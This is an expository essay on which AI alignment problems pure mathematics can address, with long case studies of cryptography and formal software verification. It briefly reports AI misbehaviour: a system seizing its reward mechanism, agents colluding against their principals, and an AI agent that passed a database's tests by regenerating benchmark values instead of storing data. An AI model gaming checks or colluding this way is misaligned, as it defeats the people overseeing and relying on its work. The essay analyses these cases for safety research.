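# Which AI Alignment Problems Are Tractable for Pure Mathematics

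## What a proof can say about an AI system

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even where they cannot check whether it does. Developers mostly work on this by experiment. They train a system, test it, and change the training when a test finds a problem. In a smaller body of mathematical work, researchers try to define what it would mean for a system to be honest or to accept correction, for example, and then prove theorems about any system that fits the definition. Here, "pure mathematical work" means definitions, theorems and counterexamples that don't require training a model. It includes computer-checked proofs but excludes training a network to see what it does, even if the results are written up mathematically.

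A theorem about an AI system covers every input its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody has tested, but the guarantee depends heavily on those assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on tests alone and cites ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI tested it for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

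### How a language model comes about

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its core is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable real parameters called weights. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the form of a typical layer as x ↦ σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of weights b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each coordinate. A modern network stacks many of these layers, with other layers in between that mix information from different positions in the text. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

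The weights start out random. The training program gives the network a stretch of human writing and computes the training loss L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Averaged over human writing, the loss equals the entropy of the distribution r of human text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(r‖s) between r and the network's distribution s. The weights don't affect the entropy, so lowering the loss pushes s towards r.

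That produces a model that imitates text well but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, they give each output a numerical score, called the reward, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check that the answer is right, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for mathematics and code.

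Developers of a language model choose the data, the shape of the network, the loss and the reward, and training then determines the behaviour. No one writes a line of code that amounts to "refuse this kind of request". The largest networks have trillions of weights, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) finds theory so far behind practice that engineers have to treat the models largely as black boxes. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) points out that in traditional verification the engineer knows the system precisely, because it is a C program or a circuit. The developer of a language model also knows it precisely in one sense, since every weight is in a file, but has no shorter description of what the weights do in terms that anyone would want to prove something about.

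### The problems inside alignment

Alignment breaks up into several problems, and mathematics has a much better grip on some than on others.

Somebody has to state the objective in a form that training can use. Levine gives the example of a content recommender meant to benefit its users. Nobody defines "benefit", and the company measures success by time spent on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or addicted then scores well because it holds their attention.

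A system may not learn its objective even when the objective is stated correctly, and Dalrymple and colleagues treat learning it as a separate problem. If the reward comes from human feedback, a system can earn the same high reward by doing what people wish or by taking control of the mechanism that issues the reward.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system on work the judge could not do. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that most AI companies try to keep their models safe by tuning them to human preferences. It warns that if this oversight breaks down in advanced science or software engineering, a powerful model could do harm with no obvious warning.

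Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use, and predicting behaviour across such a shift is hard for a reason any mathematician will recognise. Finitely many data points do not determine a function. UK AISI notes that infinitely many functions match a training set and diverge elsewhere. In a standard experiment that Levine describes, researchers rewarded an agent for picking up a coin in a video game, and in every training level they had put the coin at the far right. The agent learned to move right. Nobody could have seen the error in the training scores, and it came out when the coin moved. (This is also a failure to learn the objective. The problems overlap, and the coin agent belongs to both.)

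Cooperation is a property of a group of agents, so studying one system in isolation will not settle whether agents will cooperate. Two programs that can read each other's source code may be able to cooperate in situations where people could not trust each other, but Levine warns that the same transparency would let them collude against the people they work for. Much of the theory of such cooperation belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents.

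The most ambitious problem is certifying a whole system, including the software and machinery around the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this under "guaranteed safety by design", its term for systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a known probability. It also allows for guaranteeing only some modules, which leaves people with less to control by hand.

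### A model, a specification and a proof

Every safety theorem has three parts: a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a specification that states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a proof that the model satisfies the specification. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim as M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P", and recommends adding an explicit description E of the environment so that the assumptions about it are visible. Seshia and colleagues use the same parts with different letters, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, whose terms are world model, safety specification and verifier.

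A thermostat is enough to show the parts at work. Let time run in minutes, let T(t) be the temperature of the room and y(t) the reading of the sensor. The program switches the heater on for the next minute exactly when y(t) ≤ 24. The model consists of that rule and these assumptions:

- The room starts at 25 degrees or less.
- With the heater on, the room warms by at most half a degree a minute. With the heater off, it does not warm.
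- The sensor is accurate to half a degree: |y(t) − T(t)| ≤ 0.5.

The specification is that T(t) ≤ 25 for every t, and we prove it by induction. Suppose T(t) ≤ 25. If the heater is off for the next minute, the room does not warm, so T(t+1) ≤ 25. If it is on, then y(t) ≤ 24, so T(t) ≤ 24.5 by the accuracy of the sensor, and therefore T(t+1) ≤ 25. The bound holds for all time and for every pattern of weather that the assumptions permit.

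Suppose the sensor now sticks at 20 degrees. The program reads 20 every minute and keeps the heater on. If the room was at 20 degrees when the sensor stuck and the heater runs at full power, the room reaches 25 degrees after ten minutes and 25.5 after eleven, and it keeps getting warmer. The program has no bug and every step of the induction is still valid, but the theorem assumes a working sensor, so it no longer applies to this thermostat.

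The modelling gap is the difference between the mathematical object a theorem describes and the system that is built. Theorems of pure mathematics do not have this gap. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares safety proofs with proofs about the Riemann zeta function, a central object of number theory. According to the paper, a safety proof can be valid for the model while the deployed system fails, whereas a proof about the zeta function can't fail in this way because there is no deployed system.

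A theorem can also be true of the real system without guaranteeing what people want from it. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. Whenever the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. All the assumptions listed above still hold, since a room that only cools never warms by more than half a degree a minute. The temperature stays below 25, as proved, but the occupants freeze because the specification didn't require the room to be warm.

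*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems in software written by AI agents. The "model gap" is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one, and the "requirement gap" is the difference between the written requirements and what people wanted. In one case that has both, an AI agent told to speed up a simple database made it six times faster and passed every correctness test by having it regenerate the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The requirements omitted that a database must keep the data its clients send, and the benchmark used values that real clients would not send. Krentsel and colleagues argue that a machine-checked proof would have closed neither gap. Such a proof establishes only that the program meets the stated requirements in every situation the model admits.

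If sensors sometimes stick, the property proved in the thermostat theorem holds only with some probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple lower bound. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved over those steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. (This requires ε to bound the chance of a fault given that none has happened yet. Otherwise, only the weaker bound 1 − nε follows.) Suppose a sensor sticks with probability one in a million per minute. Over a year, which has 525,600 minutes, the bound falls to about 59%. Further proof cannot raise that figure, because ε comes from testing sensors.

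However, the proof does show where to spend money, because it relies on the sensor's accuracy in exactly one place. Suppose we add a second sensor and let the heater run only when the higher of the two readings is 24 or less. The same induction then works as long as at least one sensor is accurate. If the two fail independently and nobody ever repairs them, the figure for the year rises from 59% to about 83%. Sensors mounted side by side above the same radiator probably won't fail independently, which makes the 83% unreliable. Seshia and colleagues propose a related remedy for AI systems, which is to extract the assumptions a guarantee needs and have the system monitor them while it runs.

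This gets much harder for a learned system in an open environment. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list the variables needed to model a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers usually handle an uncertain environment by using a model that allows more behaviour than the world can produce, but Seshia and colleagues expect that doing so here would cause so many false alarms that the verification would be useless. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests verifying only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For the thermostat, that would mean proving that the heater never runs on a reading above 24. This proof needs no assumption about the sensor, but it still holds if the room passes 30 degrees. It narrows the modelling gap by moving the problem into the specification, which no longer covers the room's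 actual temperature.

Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably argue that proof is still useful despite these limits. Every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and a theorem at least makes them explicit.

### Two meanings of "tractable"

Calling a problem tractable can mean that someone can prove the theorem, or that the theorem, once proved, would change what someone builds or permits. People easily confuse the two meanings, and those who choose or fund problems can waste time and money as a result.

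In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof. Now that AI systems are proving major open theorems, finding a proof is no longer the main obstacle.

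The other sense of the word has not become any easier to satisfy. The two-sensor thermostat passes, in its small way, since the proof leads somebody to buy a sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a larger case from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit deeper theory with bringing the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. (Better materials presumably helped.)

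Mathematicians could prove many theorems that would change nothing, at least as they stand. UK AISI asks for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware companies use. It contrasts these with results about Solomonoff inductors, which are ideal predictors that weigh every computable hypothesis and that no computer can run. A theorem about such a predictor may still be useful if its definitions carry over to something that can be built, but whoever proposes the theorem ought to argue that they do.

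Regulators and companies would act on a guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, but nobody can currently state such a guarantee precisely. As Dalrymple and colleagues observe, whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world outside the conversation, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A guarantee that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful would instead require a definition of a network's beliefs and a way to identify them from its weights.

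## How number theory and lattices came to decide security

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy took some comfort in the uselessness of his subject. Nobody had yet found a use for it in war, and he doubted that anyone would for a long time. By the end of the 1970s, people were using number theory to keep secrets, and a discovery in the field can now force governments and companies to replace their equipment. Cryptography is probably the best example of pure mathematics that proved tractable in both senses, because people could prove the theorems and the theorems changed what people built.

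### RSA by hand

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to agree on a shared key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the receiver instead publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a second key private for decrypting. In 1978, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, the first fully practical system of this kind, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

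The receiver picks two primes p and q, publishes n = pq and an exponent e, and keeps secret a number d for which ed leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 5 and q = 11, then n = 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40. With e = 3, d = 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1. The sender encrypts a message m as mᵉ modulo n, so the message 2 becomes 2³ = 8. The receiver decrypts it by raising 8 to the 27th power modulo 55, using repeated squaring: 8² ≡ 9, 8⁴ ≡ 26, 8⁸ ≡ 16 and 8¹⁶ ≡ 36. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the result is 36 × 16 × 9 × 8 ≡ 2, the original message.

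This provably always works. By Fermat's little theorem, from 1640, mᵖ⁻¹ ≡ 1 modulo p whenever p does not divide m. Since ed = 1 + k(p − 1)(q − 1) for some integer k, mᵉᵈ is m times a power of mᵖ⁻¹, so it is congruent to m modulo p. If p divides m, both are 0 modulo p. The same argument works for q, and because p and q are different primes, mᵉᵈ ≡ m modulo n.

Nobody has proved that an eavesdropper can't decrypt the message too. Anyone who factors 55 can find 40 and then 27, and the only protection in practice is that n has two thousand bits or more. We assume that factoring such numbers is infeasible. This is a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem, and proving it would also prove P ≠ NP. The evidence is that people have studied factoring for about 350 years, by SMBlog's count, without finding a fast method for ordinary computers. RSA's security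 depends on a slightly stronger assumption. Finding d from n and e is provably as hard as factoring, but nobody has proved that an eavesdropper needs d, since there might be a direct way to take e-th roots modulo n.

The toy example has another flaw. With e = 3, the message 2 encrypts to 8 however large n is, so an eavesdropper can recover it by taking an ordinary cube root. Real systems mix random padding into the message before encrypting it. Without padding, the system would leak even if the theorem and the hardness assumption were both true.

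### Elliptic curves

In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed replacing arithmetic modulo n with arithmetic on an elliptic curve, the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. The line through two points on the curve meets it at a third point, and reflecting that third point in the horizontal axis gives their sum. The formulas for this addition also work with coordinates modulo a prime. On this curve modulo 17, the point P = (5, 1) gives 2P = (6, 3) and 3P = (10, 6), and 19P is the zero of the group.

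Computing kP by repeated doubling is quick even when k has 77 digits, but recovering k from P and kP seems very slow. Two people can therefore agree on a secret in public. One sends aP, the other sends bP, and both can compute abP. The group law is a theorem, but the difficulty of finding k is another hardness assumption.

Curves appealed to cryptographers because they seemed to resist an older attack on multiplication modulo a prime. That attack speeds up the search by breaking numbers into small prime factors, and points on a well-chosen curve have no obvious counterpart to small primes. The best published attack on such a curve with N points takes about √N steps, or 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve, so the keys can be much shorter than RSA keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged people to move from RSA to curves in 2005. Ten years later it told those who had not yet moved to wait, because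 it was now worried about quantum computers. Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would break both systems.

### Lattices and hardness on average

The replacement came mostly from lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some linearly independent vectors, a regular grid of points that may be badly skewed. Finding the shortest nonzero vector is easy in two dimensions, but no one knows how to do it efficiently in several hundred dimensions when starting from a skewed set of vectors, with or without a quantum computer.

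Cryptography needs problems that are hard on random instances, because keys are chosen at random. A problem can be hard in the worst case, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, while nearly all random instances are easy. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai connected the two kinds of hardness for lattices. In his problem, one is given a matrix A of random integers modulo q and must find a short nonzero integer vector x with Ax ≡ 0 modulo q. He proved that any efficient algorithm that solves this for a noticeable fraction of random matrices could be used to efficiently approximate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice, to within a factor polynomial in the dimension. If that approximation is hard for even a few lattices, then random keys based on his problem are hard to break.

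Oded Regev proved a similar result in 2005 for a problem that makes encryption easier. The problem is to find a secret vector s from a published random matrix A and the vector b = As + e modulo q, where the entries of e are small random errors. Gaussian elimination would recover s at once if there were no errors, but it multiplies them until they swamp the answer. Regev proved that an efficient method for finding s would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice.

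To encrypt one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the published equations and, if the bit is 1, adds q/2 to the right-hand side. The receiver, who knows s, computes the left-hand side and subtracts it from the right. The result is close to 0 if the bit is 0 and close to q/2 if it is 1.

These systems are slow, so the versions in wide use take their matrices from polynomial arithmetic, where a few entries determine all the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two such standards in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Their extra structure saves space but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

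### Knapsacks and isogenies

Other cryptosystems based on equally respectable mathematics failed. In 1978, the same year as RSA, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one based on the subset-sum or "knapsack" problem, which asks which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, which many people took as a good sign for the system's security.

The private key is an easy list in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7. The receiver disguises it by multiplying by 7 modulo 15, which gives the public list 14, 6, 4. To send the bits 101, the sender adds the first and third numbers and gets 18. The receiver multiplies by 13 modulo 15, which undoes the multiplication by 7, and gets 9. Since 9 = 2 + 7, the bits are 101.

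Shamir broke the basic system in 1982. Let wᵢ be the private numbers, bᵢ the public ones, M the modulus and u the multiplier that recovers the private numbers from the public ones. For each i there is a whole number kᵢ with ubᵢ − kᵢM = wᵢ, and dividing by bᵢM gives u/M − kᵢ/bᵢ = wᵢ/(bᵢM). The first few private numbers are tiny compared with M, so the first few fractions kᵢ/bᵢ lie extremely close to u/M. Finding such fractions is an integer programming problem in a handful of variables, and Hendrik Lenstra had just shown how to solve those efficiently. The NP-completeness theorem still held, but it concerns the worst case, and every Merkle–Hellman key is an easy problem in disguise.

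SIKE lasted longer. It used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves that preserve addition. The private key is an isogeny from a known starting curve, and the public key is the curve where it ends, along with the images of certain points that the other party needs. In July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant systems. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. Their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest proposed security level in 62 minutes on a single processor core, and they later cut this to about ten minutes.

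Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in work on curves of genus two that had no cryptographic purpose. The theorem gives a condition under which an isogeny from a product of two elliptic curves leads to another such product, which rarely happens. They guessed a small part of the secret isogeny and used the published points to build a map from a product of two elliptic curves. If the guess was correct, the map led to another product, so they could confirm each part of the secret before going on to the next. The attack needs those published points, and it does not solve the general problem of finding an isogeny between two given curves. Within a year, other cryptographers were using Kani's theorem to design signatures.

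### The dispute over "provable security"

SIKE had a security proof, and the proof is still valid. It showed that anyone who broke the full system could also solve a certain isogeny problem, but that problem turned out to be easy. Security proofs in public-key cryptography are generally conditional in this way. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that for many systems people can prove that an efficient attack would solve a particular mathematical problem, but whether that problem is hard remains open.

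Koblitz, who had co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, attacked the habit of calling such systems "provably secure" in a series of papers with Alfred Menezes that began in 2004. They pointed to a padding method for RSA whose security proof appeared in 1994. Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof in 2001, after the method had entered standards.

They also objected that many reductions are too inefficient to guarantee any security at real key sizes. Suppose a proof turns an attack of T steps into a solution of the underlying problem in 2⁶⁰T steps, and the best known solution takes 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack of 2⁷⁰ steps would then yield a solution in 2¹³⁰ steps, which is slower than the best known, so the proof doesn't rule out such an attack, even though an organisation with enough computers could run it. In 2016 Koblitz, Menezes and two colleagues found Regev's reduction far too loose to justify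 any practical key size. Designers of lattice systems instead set key sizes from the best known attacks.

Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes misunderstood the purpose of theoretical work. Defenders could also say that Shoup found the gap because there was a written proof to check, and that others repaired the proof for RSA in the same year. As for lost efficiency, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had been arguing since the 1990s that every proof should state its loss as a number, so that engineers can choose larger keys to cover it. This seems the best answer when the loss is modest, but a loss as large as Regev's would make the keys unusable. Ajtai and Regev gave designers something Merkle and Hellman never had, a good reason to expect that random keys have no systematic weakness.

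Even that reason depends on the worst-case problem being hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, returns to a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a structured version of Regev's problem. That proof assumes worst-case hardness for ideal lattices, the most structured kind, and Bernstein contends that no expert would now advocate relying on them. (He is a long-standing critic of NIST's choices and co-designed a rival system.)

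### Assumptions under attack in 2026

AI systems have sharply increased the effort that goes into breaking such assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature system under review at NIST. Anthropic's model had found a symmetry of the lattice that the designers had missed, and CyberScoop reported that this halves the effective strength of a key. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the expected work for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, and that the model needed about 60 hours to develop and check the attack. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public announcement, though they had known of the attack since June. The security vendor Qtonic Quantum pointed out that HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

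The lattice results Anthropic released on 30 November are more abstract. The main one is a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These lattices consist of k blocks, each built from polynomial arithmetic of degree n. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time for fixed k is n to the power O(log n), far below the exponential growth cryptographers had expected.

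For ML-KEM, n is 256, so with the hidden constants set to one, the formula gives 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, few enough to be alarming. But the real constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The speed-up also appears only as n grows, whereas both standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising k.

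Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys carries more risk than the attack does. The review group, which expects the attack to improve, recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, at the highest security level each application can support, and standardising alternatives built on different mathematics. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The attack exploits the structure that made the systems fast, and other findings in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for *unstructured* lattices.

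Weaknesses in systems already in use had more immediate effects. On 2 December the NSA called for a move to post-quantum cryptography right away, citing discoveries by AI companies. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The NSA had listed algorithms to look for, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance had already omitted those curves.

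The day after both wrote, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use the 256-bit curve P-256. That makes Valsorda's reading more likely. The status of RSA is less clear. SMBlog takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, but Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who warned about both RSA and elliptic curves after receiving a briefing.

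Some assumptions outside cryptography have also proved false. The obvious methods for deciding whether any three of n numbers sum to zero take about n² steps, and for decades computer scientists assumed that no algorithm could run in n to any fixed power below 2. They similarly assumed that no algorithm could find the shortest route between every pair of points in an n-point network in n to any fixed power below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions in October 2026 with a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. These improvements are too small to speed up software in practice. For a billion numbers, the first saves less than 2% of the steps, before any overhead.

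It still matters for theory because researchers had derived many other lower bounds from these two hypotheses, and those derivations now start from a false premise. Slightly weaker versions of the hypotheses could still be true. OpenAI has also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The Cryptography Incident Review Group notes that this refutation has already led to new attacks that break structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time without a quantum computer.

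The evidence for a hardness assumption is that attempts to refute it have failed. One AI system did more searching for an attack on HAWK in 60 hours than researchers had done in four years. A mathematician who bases a safety argument on such an assumption should therefore ask how hard people have tried to break it, and expect the answer to change quickly.

### Why the mathematics transferred

Cryptographers choose the object to fit the theorem. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman wanted a function that is easy to compute and hard to undo, and they built one out of integers modulo n because Fermat's theorem holds there. Computers can do integer arithmetic exactly, so the mathematics describes this part of the system almost exactly. If the object proves inadequate, people can replace it, as Google is doing with P-256. Developers of language models can't choose the function so freely, because training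 determines it. They do choose the arrangements around the model, such as the rules by which one system checks another's work, and designing those to fit a theorem has a better chance of working.

The specification is also short, whereas nobody has a definition of harmful advice that is nearly as brief. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the standard definition of security in 1982. An attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, chosen by a coin flip, and guesses which it was. The system is secure if no efficient attacker guesses right noticeably more than half the time. Nobody has to say which messages are sensitive or what harm a leak would do. The definition is also demanding, and RSA without padding fails it because the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext it received.

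Finally, the definition fixes who the adversary is. It covers every algorithm that runs within a time limit and sees only a stated list of things, so nobody has to predict the attacker's strategy. The weak point is the list. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover RSA private keys by timing how long a computer took to use them, and running time was not on the list. Bugs in the program are a further problem, which belongs to software verification. For an AI system the adversary might be a user, or the trained model itself, and a complete list of what a capable model can see and influence would be far harder to write. (A precise adversary can also yield bad news, such as proofs that certain filters on AI systems must fail.)

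### The mathematics that found no use

Defenders of pure mathematics like to tell the story of Hardy and RSA, a case selected because it ended well. Very few of the more than four million mathematical publications listed by the reviewing service zbMATH have had any bearing on security. RSA needed Fermat's little theorem and large primes, but none of Hardy's own research. Selection also happens within cryptography. NIST accepted 69 submissions to its post-quantum competition in 2017 and had chosen five for standardisation by 2025. Attacks broke some of the others, and many lost to faster or more compact schemes.

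The delays are a further warning to anyone with a deadline. Fermat's theorem was more than three centuries old when RSA used it, and Kani's was 25 years old when it was used to break SIKE. Ajtai and Regev had cryptography in mind from the start, but lattice standards still took until 2024, 28 years after Ajtai's proof. Aiming at an application evidently helps, but even then progress was slow when people had to do all the mathematics themselves.

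A fair argument for funding mathematics in general is that nobody in 1940 could have predicted which theorems would be useful, so the only way to get them was to support the whole subject. But this gives no reason to expect that a particular theorem about idealised agents will be among the few that someone uses.

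## How logic became software verification, and where verified systems failed

A theorem about RSA or lattices does not protect against a bug in the program that does the encryption. Formal verification addresses such bugs with a computer-checked proof that a program or design meets its specification. It grew out of mathematical logic, which people developed for other reasons. Bertrand Russell, for example, introduced types in the 1900s to keep paradoxes out of set theory, and type systems based on his idea now help to check software. Some verified programs have been in use for more than a decade, so we can compare what was proved about them with how they behaved in practice.

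### Proving a program correct by hand

The rules of a programming language fix what each line of a program does, so in principle one can deduce the program's behaviour from its text. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces this idea from a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, through Robert Floyd's work in 1967, to C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper. That paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, reduced this reasoning to a few axioms and rules. Its statements have the form P{Q}R, now called a Hoare triple, which means that if P is true before the program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards.

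The two most important rules cover assignment and loops. Under the assignment rule, for a statement to hold of x after the instruction x := f, it must hold of f beforehand. The loop rule uses an invariant, a statement that each pass through the loop preserves. If the invariant is true when the loop starts, then when the loop stops, the invariant is still true and the condition for continuing is false.

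Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables nonnegative integers:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

For x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), where the loop stops because 5 > 2. The invariant is x = r + y × q, which holds after the first two assignments because x = x + y × 0.

To check a pass through the loop, we work backwards. For the invariant to hold after q := 1 + q, we need x = r + y × (1 + q) before that instruction. For this to hold after the preceding instruction, r := r − y, we need x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q) before it. Since y ≤ r inside the loop, r − y is not negative, and the right-hand side simplifies to r + y × q, which is the invariant again. So when the loop stops, x = r + y × q and r < y, which makes q the quotient and r the remainder.

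The triple only covers runs that finish, so it is also true for y = 0, when the loop never stops. Hoare pointed out this gap. He also noted that the result depends on the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and on the hardware. He thought that if people proved those correct too, confidence in a program would be limited "only by the reliability of the electronics".

### The case against verification

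Ten years later, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that none of this would work for real software. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, rephrase it, generalise it and use it, and somebody notices if it is wrong. They thought the verification of a program could never earn trust this way because it is so long and dull that nobody would read it.

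They also objected that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no formal method can guarantee that the specification matches that idea. Specifications of real systems are enormous and change all the time. The French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates. They predicted that an automatic verifier would never pass a real system, and they feared that if it ever did, people would trust the result too much and leave out the usual safeguards.

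The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied in a letter to the editor, thought De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made some excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. In his view, they had offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

### Letting computers read the proofs

W. D. Maurer pointed out in another early reply that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. People could likewise leave verifications unread and rely on a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step of a formal proof.

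Many proof assistants rely on a correspondence between proofs and programs that Haskell Curry noticed in the 1950s and William Howard set out in 1969. In ordinary programming, a type might record that a function takes two integers and returns two integers, and the compiler can check this without running the function. A richer type could also specify that, given x and a positive y, the function returns q and r with x = r + y × q and r < y. To write a function of that type, the programmer has to supply a proof that the returned numbers meet these conditions. The type then works as a theorem and the program as its proof, so checking the proof amounts to checking the program's type.

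De Millo and colleagues proposed that a specification is like a theorem and a program like its proof, which they considered a better analogy than the verifiers' own. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) point out the irony that this idea, with "type" in place of "specification", was already driving research on proof assistants.

Lean follows this approach. Isabelle's usual logic is a different descendant of Russell's types, but both systems pass every proof through a small trusted core. A person or an AI system can find a proof by any means, however unreliable, because the core rejects invalid steps. (The core could have a bug of its own, but it is far smaller than the programs people use it to verify.)

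### An operating system and a compiler

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to raw machine instructions. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C and the Isabelle proof at 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

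The proof compares three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, a more detailed version and the C code. Klein and colleagues defined when a state of one description corresponds to a state of the next. They proved that whenever two states correspond and the more detailed description takes a step, the more abstract one can take a step to a corresponding state. By induction, every run of the C code matches a run that the specification allows. The model allows programs running on the kernel to do anything, including attack the kernel. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which play the same role as x = r + y × q but describe the kernel's data.

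Student projects and adapting the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest. The verification found another 144. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work also verified the machine code on some processors, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct there.

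The seL4 developers report that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a defect in the verified code relative to its specification. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that nobody could verify a working system, although seL4 is tiny compared with most commercial software.

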